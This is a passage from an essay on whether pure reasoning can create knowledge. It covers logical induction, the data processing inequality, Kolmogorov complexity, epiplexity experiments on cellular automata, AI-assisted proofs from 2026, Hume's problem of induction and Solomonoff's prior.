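Arithmetic gives a simpler example. A reasoner with limited time and memory has to work to learn that 2,021 is 43 × 47, even though this was true before anyone checked and carries zero bits of information by Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure.

Suppose a woman wants to know whether 2,021 is prime. Of the whole numbers from 1,900 to 2,100, 27 are prime, so a reasonable starting probability is about 13%. She divides 2,021 by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and each division leaves a remainder. Only 47 numbers in the range pass these four tests, and 27 of them are prime, so her probability should rise to about 57%. She then tries the remaining primes up to 41, and none of them divides 2,021 exactly either. Only 28 numbers in the range pass all thirteen tests, and 27 of them are prime, so she should now be about 96% sure that 2,021 is prime. Then she divides by 43 and gets exactly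 47, which proves that 2,021 is not prime.

The reasoner has seen nothing of the world except her own working, yet each step gave her a good reason to change her mind. Until the last division, the evidence misled her, as evidence from the senses can, by suggesting that 2,021 was prime. With a little luck, she might have noticed that 2,021 is 45² − 2², which immediately gives (45 − 2) × (45 + 2).

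Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of learning. It requires a reasoner to give every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start, so the woman should have been certain that 2,021 was not prime before she did any arithmetic. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

### Probabilities for statements that nobody has proved

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues offered a theory of how probabilities should change with computation alone. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. The market sets new prices every day, while a separate program slowly proves theorems.

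The traders in this market are computer programs that must choose their trades reasonably quickly. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed amount. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs in some outcome consistent with the theorems proved so far. A *logical inductor* is a computable method of setting prices that no such trader can exploit.

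The ban on exploitation forces the market to learn. Suppose that a slow program outputs 7 for every number it is given, but that proving this for any particular number takes a very long time. If the market kept pricing the statement "it outputs 7 on this number" at 50 cents, a trader could keep buying, gain 50 cents whenever another proof came in, and limit its risk by waiting for old bets to pay off before making new ones. To prevent this, the prices must approach a dollar, even for statements whose proofs are still far off. The market in effect generalizes from proved cases to unproved ones. Where no fast trader could find a pattern, as seems likely for remote digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" should settle near 10 cents.

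Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day it finds prices at which the combined bets of a growing list of traders can make almost no profit, no matter which statements turn out to be true. These prices are its probabilities, which converge and, in the limit, obey the ordinary laws of probability.

The theory shows that it can be rational to change a probability without making any observation. It is much less useful as a guide to doing mathematics, because its guarantees cover only what happens eventually, with no practical limit on how long that takes, and its algorithm is far too slow to run on interesting problems. Later researchers proposed epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a bounded reasoner can find in data.

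### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest practical evidence that deduction can produce new knowledge comes from AI systems. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved at least 372 long-standing mathematical problems within weeks. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that experts had failed for decades to solve many of them. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the release included 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics on one ranking.

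SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* describes the Jacobian conjecture, which is roughly that if a function uses polynomials to move points around and never flattens or folds the space around any point, another polynomial function can undo it. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a counterexample in more than two dimensions. The formula fits in a single social media post. Mathematicians could have checked it at any time since 1939, when Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the conjecture in its general form, had they thought of it.

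The invariant subspace problem took a longer argument. The Conversation's *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* introduces it through matrices, which turn vectors into other vectors. A matrix may stretch or flip certain vectors without otherwise changing their direction, and the line through such a vector is an *invariant subspace*, because the matrix maps the line into itself. The problem is whether operators, the equivalent of matrices in infinitely many dimensions, always have a closed invariant subspace besides the trivial ones (the zero point and the whole space). In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators that have none, but their examples did not cover Hilbert spaces, which have well-behaved angles as well as lengths.

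On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that constructs a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem in Hilbert space. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and three separate checking programs accepted it. The result contradicts papers that Enflo and Charles Neville each posted in 2023, which argued that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace.

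Besides these two counterexamples, the year's results include a proof of a statement that mathematicians had widely believed for decades, and this proof is the most famous of them. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all have a real part of exactly 1/2. This would mean that the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, a day later, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

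None of these results required a new measurement, so a reasoner that receives no more data can still learn logical facts that no person knew. Claude, however, had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics, and it had human help. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a chain of transformations to replace that technique, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

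Other results also drew on existing ideas. Earlier in 2026, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a smaller result on the way, which Anthropic presented as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, 2026) that this proof used many things people had "toyed with" but had not put together. His first impression was that the full proof was quite different.

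Human text therefore gave the models their concepts, many of their methods and some questions worth asking, but not the evidence for the new theorems, which consists of the steps of the proofs. Similarly, a human mathematician learns what a prime is from a teacher but doesn't cite the teacher in her proofs. No one knows how far a system would get if it had never read any mathematics and trained with only the axioms and a proof checker.

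According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems, so they solved around 9%. OpenAI did not publish a list of the unsolved problems, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were harder or of a different kind. According to thezvi, most of the solutions came from a single prompt, and each took only about three hours of computing on average. The agents might solve many of the other problems with more time.

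We have no reason to expect the same success with contingent facts. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the units of text that models process) without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure is weak evidence, but the article also makes the more general point that several theories of physics can be consistent, so physicists need experiments to choose between them.

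### Where the axioms come from

A proof passes justification from its axioms to its theorem, so it can't justify the axioms. The invariant subspace proof relies on Lean's three standard axioms, and so does the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude completed in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Mathematicians argued for decades about one of the three, the axiom of choice. It is roughly the claim that, for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each, even if nobody can state a rule for picking.

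A list of axioms also cannot settle everything. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, a statement about whole numbers, G, that is true exactly if the system contains no proof of G. If there were a proof of G, the system could prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false, which would make the system inconsistent. Since the system is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true. Barkley Rosser later improved the argument to give a statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

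A reasoner can conclude that G is true, which the system cannot prove, only by assuming that the system is consistent. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. She can add that assumption as a new axiom, but the larger system will then have a G of its own. A logical inductor doesn't escape the problem, because if the theorem-proving program can never prove or disprove a statement, the price of that statement never settles at zero or one dollar.

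Gödel's G is an artificial example, but mathematicians have also found questions they care about that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Provided the axioms are consistent, Gödel showed that they cannot disprove the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it. Some philosophers conclude that the hypothesis has no definite truth value, in which case there is no fact for a reasoner to learn. Others think it is true or false and that mathematicians need better axioms.

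One of the two ways Gödel suggested for finding new axioms is to think harder about what a set is. That has gone badly wrong before. Gottlob Frege built his system on a principle that implied that every condition defines a set. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that this leads to a contradiction, because the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not.

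Gödel's other suggestion was to judge a possible axiom by its consequences. An axiom might have so many independently checkable consequences, and simplify so many proofs, that mathematicians should accept it much as physicists accept a successful theory. This is abduction, and its data are theorems and calculations. A reasoner without senses could therefore use this method, but would lose the guarantee that deduction provides.

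### Whether a computer's proof gives a priori knowledge

The Riemann proof revives the dispute between Tymoczko and Burge over the four colour theorem. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer makes the knowledge empirical, while Burge compared the computer to memory. This time, no person could at first follow the reasoning. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, as saying that no human yet fully understood the proof.

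Duede and Davey hold that a priori knowledge requires people to understand what the program does at each step. This rules out simply trusting Claude, but not trusting the proof checkers, which apply a fixed set of known rules. The Lean organisations used several checkers, two of which, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the result could be wrong only if all the checkers have bugs that nobody has noticed.

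Tymoczko could answer that this claim, however probable, is still about equipment. Even a proof that a checker is correct assumes that the chip carries out its instructions. But a mathematician who checks a long proof by hand depends on her brain in much the same way. Enflo, a leading expert on invariant subspaces, reached the wrong conclusion in his 2023 argument. If relying on a fallible physical process makes knowledge empirical, then most mathematical knowledge is empirical, with or without computers. That is a reason to prefer Burge's view.

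Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person has to check that this statement is the one Riemann made. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the version of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library, but somebody still has to understand the definitions in that library. *Go Check Yourself* did this for the invariant subspace problem by expanding every definition in the statement. It also removed the condition that the subspace must be closed, which makes the theorem false, and confirmed that the proof then failed.

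People can therefore know the same theorem on different grounds. A newspaper reader who believes that the Riemann hypothesis is true relies on testimony, so her justification is a posteriori on the broad definition of experience. On Burge's view, a programmer who understands the checker and runs it on the code may have a priori justification without knowing why the theorem is true. Someone who works through the argument would have that justification and also know why. Working through it is becoming easier. According to Defector, programmers have cut the proof to about 300,000 lines, and in one version to 76,000, and leading mathematicians are beginning to understand it. Many of them care more about understanding the proof than about whether the hypothesis is true. After OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem in September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours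 in mathematics, published an open letter. They warned that AI companies might close lines of inquiry early without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

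## Whether computation can create information

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis without any new measurements. Yet the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, seems to rule out creating information by computation. If it does, thinking could never give a reasoner information that its data didn't already contain.

### The data processing inequality

Suppose someone hides a coin under one of four cups, each equally likely. A sensor reports only whether the coin is under the left pair or the right pair, and a computer processes the report. Call the coin's position X, the report Y and the computer's output Z.

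The *entropy* of X, written H(X), is the average number of bits it takes to say what X is. For equally likely possibilities it is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so four cups give 2 bits. Once the report has come in, two cups remain. The remaining uncertainty, H(X | Y), is 1 bit. The *mutual information* between X and Y is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

The inequality covers any chain in which X leads to Y and Y alone leads to Z. In every such chain,

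I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

so nothing the computer does with the report can yield more than 1 bit about where the coin is.

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, derives this from the chain rule, H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X), which allows us to add up uncertainty one variable at a time. It follows that Y and Z together provide the same information about X in whichever order we learn them:

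I(X; Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z | Y)

I(X; Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y | Z)

I(X;Z | Y) is what Z adds about X for someone who already has Y. It is zero because Z depends on X only through Y. I(X;Y | Z) is what Y adds about X for someone who already has Z. It can't be negative because, on average over all possible reports, learning something never increases uncertainty, although a single surprising report can leave a person less sure. Setting the two lines equal gives I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y | Z), so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y).

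Whether the computer always names the left-hand cup of the reported pair or picks one of the two at random, it is right half the time and its output carries 1 bit about the coin. If it ignores the report, its output carries no information about the coin. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, also proves Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for a given amount of leftover uncertainty. With four possibilities and 1 bit left over, any method of guessing must be wrong at least 19% of the time. For the cups, the lowest possible error rate is 50%. Fano's bound is lower because it also covers cases where the leftover uncertainty is spread less evenly.

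Y has to include everything the reasoner has that bears on X. Suppose one notebook contains a random string of 0s and 1s, and another contains a binary message with each digit flipped where the random string has a 1. Neither notebook alone carries any information about the message, but anyone with both can work it out. This does not violate the inequality, because Y includes both notebooks, and together they already contained the message.

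Processing can also shorten data without losing anything relevant. In an exercise by Tulsiani, someone repeatedly tosses a coin that has one of two known biases. The number of heads carries exactly as much information about the bias as the full list of tosses. The count is also much easier to use, but mutual information doesn't measure ease of use.

### The same limit for individual strings

Shannon's measures need probabilities, so they don't apply to one particular string of digits. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently came up with a measure that does, which Solomonoff used to construct a prior. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by no more than a fixed amount that doesn't depend on x.

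A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because fewer than one string in a million has a program 20 bits shorter than itself. The first million binary digits of pi look just as irregular, but a short program can calculate them, and specifying how many digits to print takes only about 30 more bits.

The information that x has about y is the number of bits that x saves in describing y. Leonid Levin proved that processing cannot increase it by much, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a version of the result. If a program q turns x into z, then, up to a constant,

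I(z:y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(q)

The term K(q) accounts for any information about y that the program contains. If the programmer had looked under the cups and written the coin's location into the code, the output would reveal that location, but the information would have come from the programmer's observation.

A program that makes random choices can exceed this limit only by luck. The chance of gaining d bits is about 2⁻ᵈ, or one in a billion for 30 bits. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) presents a similar inequality as confirmation that blind guessing is a poor way to learn about something. Levin also used this kind of result to strengthen Gödel's theorem by showing that a reasoner who chose new axioms by tossing coins would have no real chance of reaching a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic.

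Kolmogorov's measure makes the scandal of deduction look even worse. A short program could check every possible proof in order of length until it found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The shortest proof therefore has hardly more Kolmogorov complexity than the axioms and the statement of the hypothesis, however many pages it fills. The program might need longer than the age of the universe to find it, but K(x) depends only on a program's length, not its running time.

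No program can calculate the complexity K(x) of every string x. If one could, a fairly short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. That short program would then print the string, so the string's complexity could not be above a billion bits.

### Yudkowsky's argument from physics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argued in 2008 that the laws of physics make it impossible to form accurate beliefs about something without observing it. His essay *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (on the website Read the Sequences) starts from Liouville's theorem, under which the volume of states that a closed physical system might be in stays the same over time. In a simplified world with a finite number of states, this means that two different starting states never lead to the same later state, so four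 possibilities can't turn into one.

A refrigerator moves uncertainty from one part of a system to another without reducing the total. In Yudkowsky's example, subsystem Y might start in any of four states and always ends in state 1. Subsystem X starts in state 1 and ends in state 2, 4, 6 or 8, depending on where Y started, so the whole system has four possible states both before and after. Yudkowsky thinks the second law of thermodynamics follows from this, since nobody can reduce entropy in one place without increasing it somewhere else.

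In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a way to violate the second law of thermodynamics. A "demon" watches the molecules in a box of gas and operates a gate, letting fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One side of the box gets hot and the other gets cold, apparently without any work being done.

Yudkowsky gives the gas, Y, four equally likely states, and gives the demon, M, a memory with four states. Suppose the memory already matches the gas. Each has 2 bits of entropy, but they share 2 bits of mutual information, so their joint entropy is

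H(M,Y) = H(M) + H(Y) − I(M;Y) = 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits

The demon can now put the gas into state 1 whichever state it started in. The possible pairs of memory and gas states change from (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4) to (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) and (4,1). There are still four possibilities, as Liouville's theorem requires. The gas now has no entropy, but the demon has used up its knowledge to cool it, and the demon's memory is no longer correlated with the state of the gas.

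If the demon's memory starts out unrelated to the gas, there are 16 equally likely pairs of memory and gas states, or 4 bits of joint entropy. If the demon could make its memory match the gas without observing it, those 16 pairs would become four, which Liouville's theorem forbids. The demon could then cool the gas, having destroyed 2 bits of entropy. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind cannot gain mutual information with something without interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work.

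The interaction can be indirect, since we can learn where the coin is from someone who looked. The claim about work is less secure than the one about interaction. Some people say that observing doesn't have to take work, and that the work goes into erasing the memory before the next observation. Yudkowsky considers this a difference in wording, and it doesn't affect the need for interaction.

The demon's need for contact with the gas follows from the data processing inequality alone, because a memory that changes without such contact is only processing its own earlier contents. Physics adds a reason to think that no mind is exempt. Knowledge has to exist in a brain or some other physical thing, so the demon's beliefs are also subject to physical law.

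In a sequel, *Perpetual Motion Beliefs*, Yudkowsky accepts that someone might still guess correctly but argues that everyone has to give this a tiny probability. If a system has 100 bits of entropy and its possible states are equally likely, the chance of guessing its exact state is less than one in 10³⁰. A longer argument doesn't help, since each added claim makes it less likely that all of them are true.

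Yudkowsky made an exception for logical truths, which he called a complication and left aside, partly because he was still working out the formalism. Knowing a theorem does not help anyone cool a gas, and a reversible computer, which can run each of its steps backwards, can in principle prove theorems using arbitrarily little energy. He added that everything he had said was true of "the logically omniscient", and that any lesser mind would be less efficient. The Riemann proof is therefore not a counterexample to his argument.

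### Observers with limited computing power

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider observers with limited computing power. They point out that many computations seem to create information. For example, mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and AlphaZero, a program that starts with only the rules of a game, finds strategies by playing against itself. The researchers conclude that Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures of information don't capture what these computations produce, because both assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

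Shannon's measure makes the assumption implicitly, because H(X | Y) depends on how probable each value of X is given Y, not on how much work it takes to find X. By this measure, the woman who worked out the factors of 2,021 had no uncertainty about them before she started. Kolmogorov's measure makes the assumption by ignoring how long a program runs.

Pseudorandom generators show how much difference this makes. A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random "seed" into a much longer string that no reasonably fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. "Reasonably fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Suppose a generator turns 256 random bits into a million. The output has at most 256 bits of entropy, because there are only 2²⁵⁶ seeds, and an observer with unlimited time could try them all. But a fast observer can't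 predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing, so for that observer the string has almost a million bits of randomness.

Finzi and colleagues prove that whenever a pseudorandom generator stretches k bits to n bits, the entropy for a fast observer rises by almost n − k. They assume that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

A deterministic computation can increase information if we measure information by what a limited observer can't predict. But this is hardly learning, since the observer gains only a string that looks like noise.

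Xu, Zhao and colleagues had already tied information to what an observer can do with it in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They measured how well a chosen family of models can use one variable to predict another. If the family includes every possible function, the measure becomes Shannon's. They also noted that computation can create this kind of information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decrypting a text, which lets models use a text they couldn't use before. Finzi and colleagues object that this approach limits the time it takes to apply a model but not the time it takes to find one, and that it still measures only what the observer can't predict.

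### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

To separate structure from noise, Finzi and colleagues consider describing a set of data in two parts. One part is a program that gives a probability to every possible set of data. The other part fills in whatever the program leaves open. A longer program may capture more patterns and so leave less to fill in. Let P* be the program that makes the average total shortest, out of all the programs that finish within a time limit T. Then

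S_T(X) = the length of P* in bits

H_T(X) = the average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

S_T, the *epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity") of the data, measures the patterns that an observer with time T can find. H_T, the *time-bounded entropy*, measures what still looks random to that observer.

A million coin tosses have about a million bits of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program does better than a tiny one that treats every string as equally likely. A pseudorandom string also has high entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer with limited computing time. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has almost none of either. When the researchers compared real data, text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess game records and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random.

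High epiplexity is hard to prove. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), the researchers proved that the epiplexity of some data grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound grows very slowly, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. The evidence that computation can produce a lot of structure therefore comes from experiments.

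Nobody can search through every program, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. One method tracks a network's *loss*, the average number of bits it takes to encode each new piece of data using the network's predictions. The loss falls as the network picks up patterns, and the area between the falling curve and its final level gives an estimate of epiplexity. This area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss drops almost at once. It is large only when the loss falls steadily for a long time. The researchers don't just count the bits in the network's weights, because a large network that had seen little data would then seem to have learned far more than it had.

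This method is quick but not rigorous. A stricter method trains a teacher network on the real data and a student network on data the teacher generates. It counts the bits needed to specify the teacher's data to someone who already has a copy of the student. The stricter method usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. The quick method's estimates tend to be several times higher, but both methods rank data by epiplexity in largely the same order.

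### Experiments on data produced by computation

Finzi and colleagues tested whether computation creates structure by using elementary cellular automata. An automaton of this kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. The researchers chose three:

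- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state.
- Under rule 30, each cell takes its left neighbour's state, but flips it if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1.
- Under rule 54, each cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is 1.

The networks had the same design as a small language model. They received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The researchers first ran each rule for 1,000 steps from a random row to get past the atypical early patterns. They trained networks with one to nine layers, and estimated epiplexity and time-bounded entropy for 100 million tokens of output.

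The starting row determines the final one, so by Shannon's measure the final row adds no information under any of the three rules. The networks' results, however, differed greatly between rules. The networks soon learned to predict rule 15 perfectly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. They made no progress on rule 30, so time-bounded entropy was as high as it could be and epiplexity was near zero. On rule 54 they kept improving as they used more computing power. Epiplexity was high, and time-bounded entropy was between its values for the other two rules.

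Rules 30 and 54 are about equally short and ran for the same number of steps, so we can't tell from a program's length or the amount of computation whether the output will contain anything to learn. Finzi and colleagues advise people who generate training data to avoid computations that are easy to reverse. The networks did learn very little from rule 15, which is easy to reverse. But this advice isn't sufficient, because they learned nothing from rule 30, which is thought to be very hard to reverse.

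The structure in rule 54 includes "gliders", small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network that can't work through every step can use them as a shortcut. In another experiment, with 64 steps, the researchers trained some networks to predict only the final row and others to write out every fourth row as well. With little computing power, the networks that predicted only the final row did better, and their epiplexity rose at first as computing power increased. Above a certain amount, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and estimated epiplexity fell sharply, probably because these networks had found the simple underlying rule and had enough computing power to apply it repeatedly. The researchers think this is unusual and expect that more computing power normally reveals more structure in natural data.

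### Whether the two sides conflict

Finzi and colleagues claim that mutual information is the wrong measure of what a learner gains, not that the data processing inequality is false. Another of their experiments illustrates both points. They took random rows of 32 cells, hid up to five cells in each row from a network, and ran rule 30 on the whole row for four steps. The network had to predict the result one cell at a time.

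With h cells hidden, the network's loss fell to h bits and stayed there because the visible cells carry no information about the hidden ones. But the network learned to use each cell of the result, as it appeared, to narrow down what the hidden cells had been. The program that produced the data did not do this, since it had the whole row from the start. As the researchers hid more cells, epiplexity rose and the computing power the network needed to make these inferences grew exponentially.

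Hidden cells, like the exact position of the coin under the cups, are contingent states that the reasoner's data don't fully reflect. Computation can't supply the missing bits, but it can give a bounded reasoner better ways to use the bits it has, including ways that nobody put into the data.

Liouville's theorem holds for any observer, but Yudkowsky's step from mutual information to knowledge depends on who the observer is. Suppose Maxwell's demon had a correct list of where all the molecules were, written in a code it couldn't break. Its memory would share as much mutual information with the gas as if the list were in plain text, yet the demon wouldn't know when to open the gate. Mutual information therefore sets a maximum on what the demon can know, and only a demon with unlimited computing power is sure to reach it. This is enough to support Yudkowsky's conclusion about things we have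 not observed, because a mind with limited computing power can't do better than one with unlimited power. But it doesn't show that a limited mind gains nothing by thinking about the data it already has.

The inequality also doesn't prevent a reasoner from learning logical facts. Shannon's measure and Bar-Hillel and Carnap's both assign zero information to a theorem. This is trivially correct for an omniscient reasoner, but it doesn't apply to a mathematician who doesn't yet know whether the theorem is true.

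The conclusions of Finzi and colleagues depend on the time limit T. Their result about pseudorandom generators compares what a fast observer can predict before and after the computation, and without the limit the increase in information disappears. Epiplexity is defined using only programs that finish within T, which is why the epiplexity of rule 54 could fall once the networks had enough computing power to simulate it.

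Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to a simulator of financial crises. A risk model without the simulator's code can learn from the simulated prices because it has to find the patterns itself. If it has the code, the epiplexity of those prices can collapse. Either way, the model doesn't learn whether real markets behave like the simulator.

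Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will be useful. In one test, they trained networks on chess games written with either the moves first or the final position first. Putting the final position first gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks trained on that order were better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but equally good at solving chess puzzles.

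They also suggest that simulated data could replace all natural data if a large enough computer could simulate the processes that produce it. That may be true in principle, but someone would first have to give the computer the right laws, constants and starting conditions, which are contingent facts. A simulation of a universe with electrons twice as heavy as ours might contain just as much structure, and a network trained only on its output could not learn that the mass was wrong.

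## What a reasoner can expect before it has any data

A reasoner can use Bayes' rule to revise her probabilities, but not to choose the ones she starts with, called priors. If she could work out by thinking alone that some priors are better than others, she would know something about the world before observing it. Hume's argument about induction is the main reason to doubt that she can.

### Hume's argument

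Bread has nourished people so far, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's case against this inference roughly as follows:

1. The inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. This is the *uniformity principle*.
2. Any argument for the principle must either be a priori or rely on experience.
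3. A priori reasoning establishes only what we cannot deny without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change.
4. An argument from experience would be circular. It would say that the principle has worked in the past and so will work in future, which assumes the principle.
5. So there is no argument for the principle, and the inference about bread is not justified.

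Hume thought people would keep eating bread. In his view, custom, a kind of natural instinct, produces these expectations and may serve us better than reasoning would.

Some philosophers accept the circle in step 4. They say that induction may be used to support itself, since even deduction can't be justified without using deduction. But a much worse rule can be defended in the same way. *Counterinduction* is the rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. Its predictions have mostly failed, so a counterinductivist concludes, by her own rule, that they will mostly succeed. David Papineau replies that the inductive argument was never meant to convert her, only to check that our own beliefs fit together. A reliabilist can add that a reliable rule justifies beliefs even if nobody can prove that it is reliable. That may be right, but whether induction is reliable depends on what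 the world is like, so a reasoner couldn't find out just by thinking.

Step 3 leaves a gap. Perhaps a priori reasoning could show that the next loaf will *probably* nourish us, without showing that it must.

### No free lunch

Suppose a machine prints four digits, each 0 or 1. A reasoner who knows nothing else about it might treat all 16 possible strings as equally likely. If the first three digits are 000, only 0000 and 0001 are still possible. They started with the same probability, so the chance that the next digit is 0 is 1/2. With longer strings, the chance would still be 1/2 even after a thousand 0s in a row.

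The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started from a different prior, which treats every possible underlying proportion of 0s as equally likely. If n of the first N digits were 0, his *rule of succession* gives

P(next digit is 0) = (n + 1) / (N + 2)

which is 4/5 after 000. For a string of four digits, his prior gives the same probability, 1/5, to every possible number of 1s, and divides it equally among the strings with that number.

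| Number of 1s | Number of strings | Probability of each string if all are equally likely | Probability of each string under Laplace's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Laplace's prior makes 0000 four times as likely as 0001, so a reasoner who uses it and has seen 000 assigns a probability of 4/5 to the next digit being 0. Both reasoners saw the same three digits and applied Bayes' rule correctly, so their predictions differ only because their priors differ.

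Both priors also follow the *principle of indifference*, which says to give equal probabilities to possibilities you have no reason to choose between. The principle gives conflicting answers because there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities. Treating all strings as equally likely is a strong assumption, because it amounts to certainty that earlier digits carry no information about later ones.

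Rudolf Carnap described a whole family of rules, and logic doesn't determine which one to use. For two outcomes, they replace Laplace's formula with (n + k) / (N + 2k). Setting k to 1 gives Laplace's rule, while setting it to 100 gives a probability of only about 51% for another 0 after three 0s.

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, generalize the example. If all possible futures are equally likely, no method of learning can be expected to do better than guessing. A method that predicts the fourth digit will match the third is right for eight of the 16 strings, and a method that predicts the opposite is right for the other eight. To do better, a method must assume that some strings are more likely than others, and it will do badly in worlds where that assumption is false.

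### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff tried to find a prior that would work for almost any data. He imagined a universal computer, one that can run any program, and supposed that coin tosses supply the program. His prior for a string x is the probability that the computer's output starts with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p whose output starts with x

A given 10-bit program has a probability of about one in a thousand, and a given 30-bit program about one in a billion. Strings with low Kolmogorov complexity, such as a long run of 0s, therefore get a relatively high probability.

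The prior comes with a strong guarantee. If the data come from any process that a computer could simulate, including one with random elements, its predictions will almost certainly converge on the correct probabilities. There is also a limit on the total cost of its mistakes. Suppose a predictor pays −log₂ p bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability p. A 50% forecast then costs one bit, and a confident correct forecast costs almost nothing. Solomonoff's prior is a weighted mixture of processes, so if the true process μ has weight w in the mixture, then

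M(x) ≥ w × μ(x)

Taking logarithms shows that M's total log loss is at most −log₂ w bits higher than that of a predictor that used μ from the start. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the difference is at most 100 bits, even over a billion predictions.

In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts the common view that this supports *Occam's razor*, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. The proof requires only that w is above zero, so the guarantee comes from including every computable process, and it is not clear that favouring short programs contributes anything. The guarantee also assumes that the data come from a computable process, which is a very broad assumption but still one about the world.

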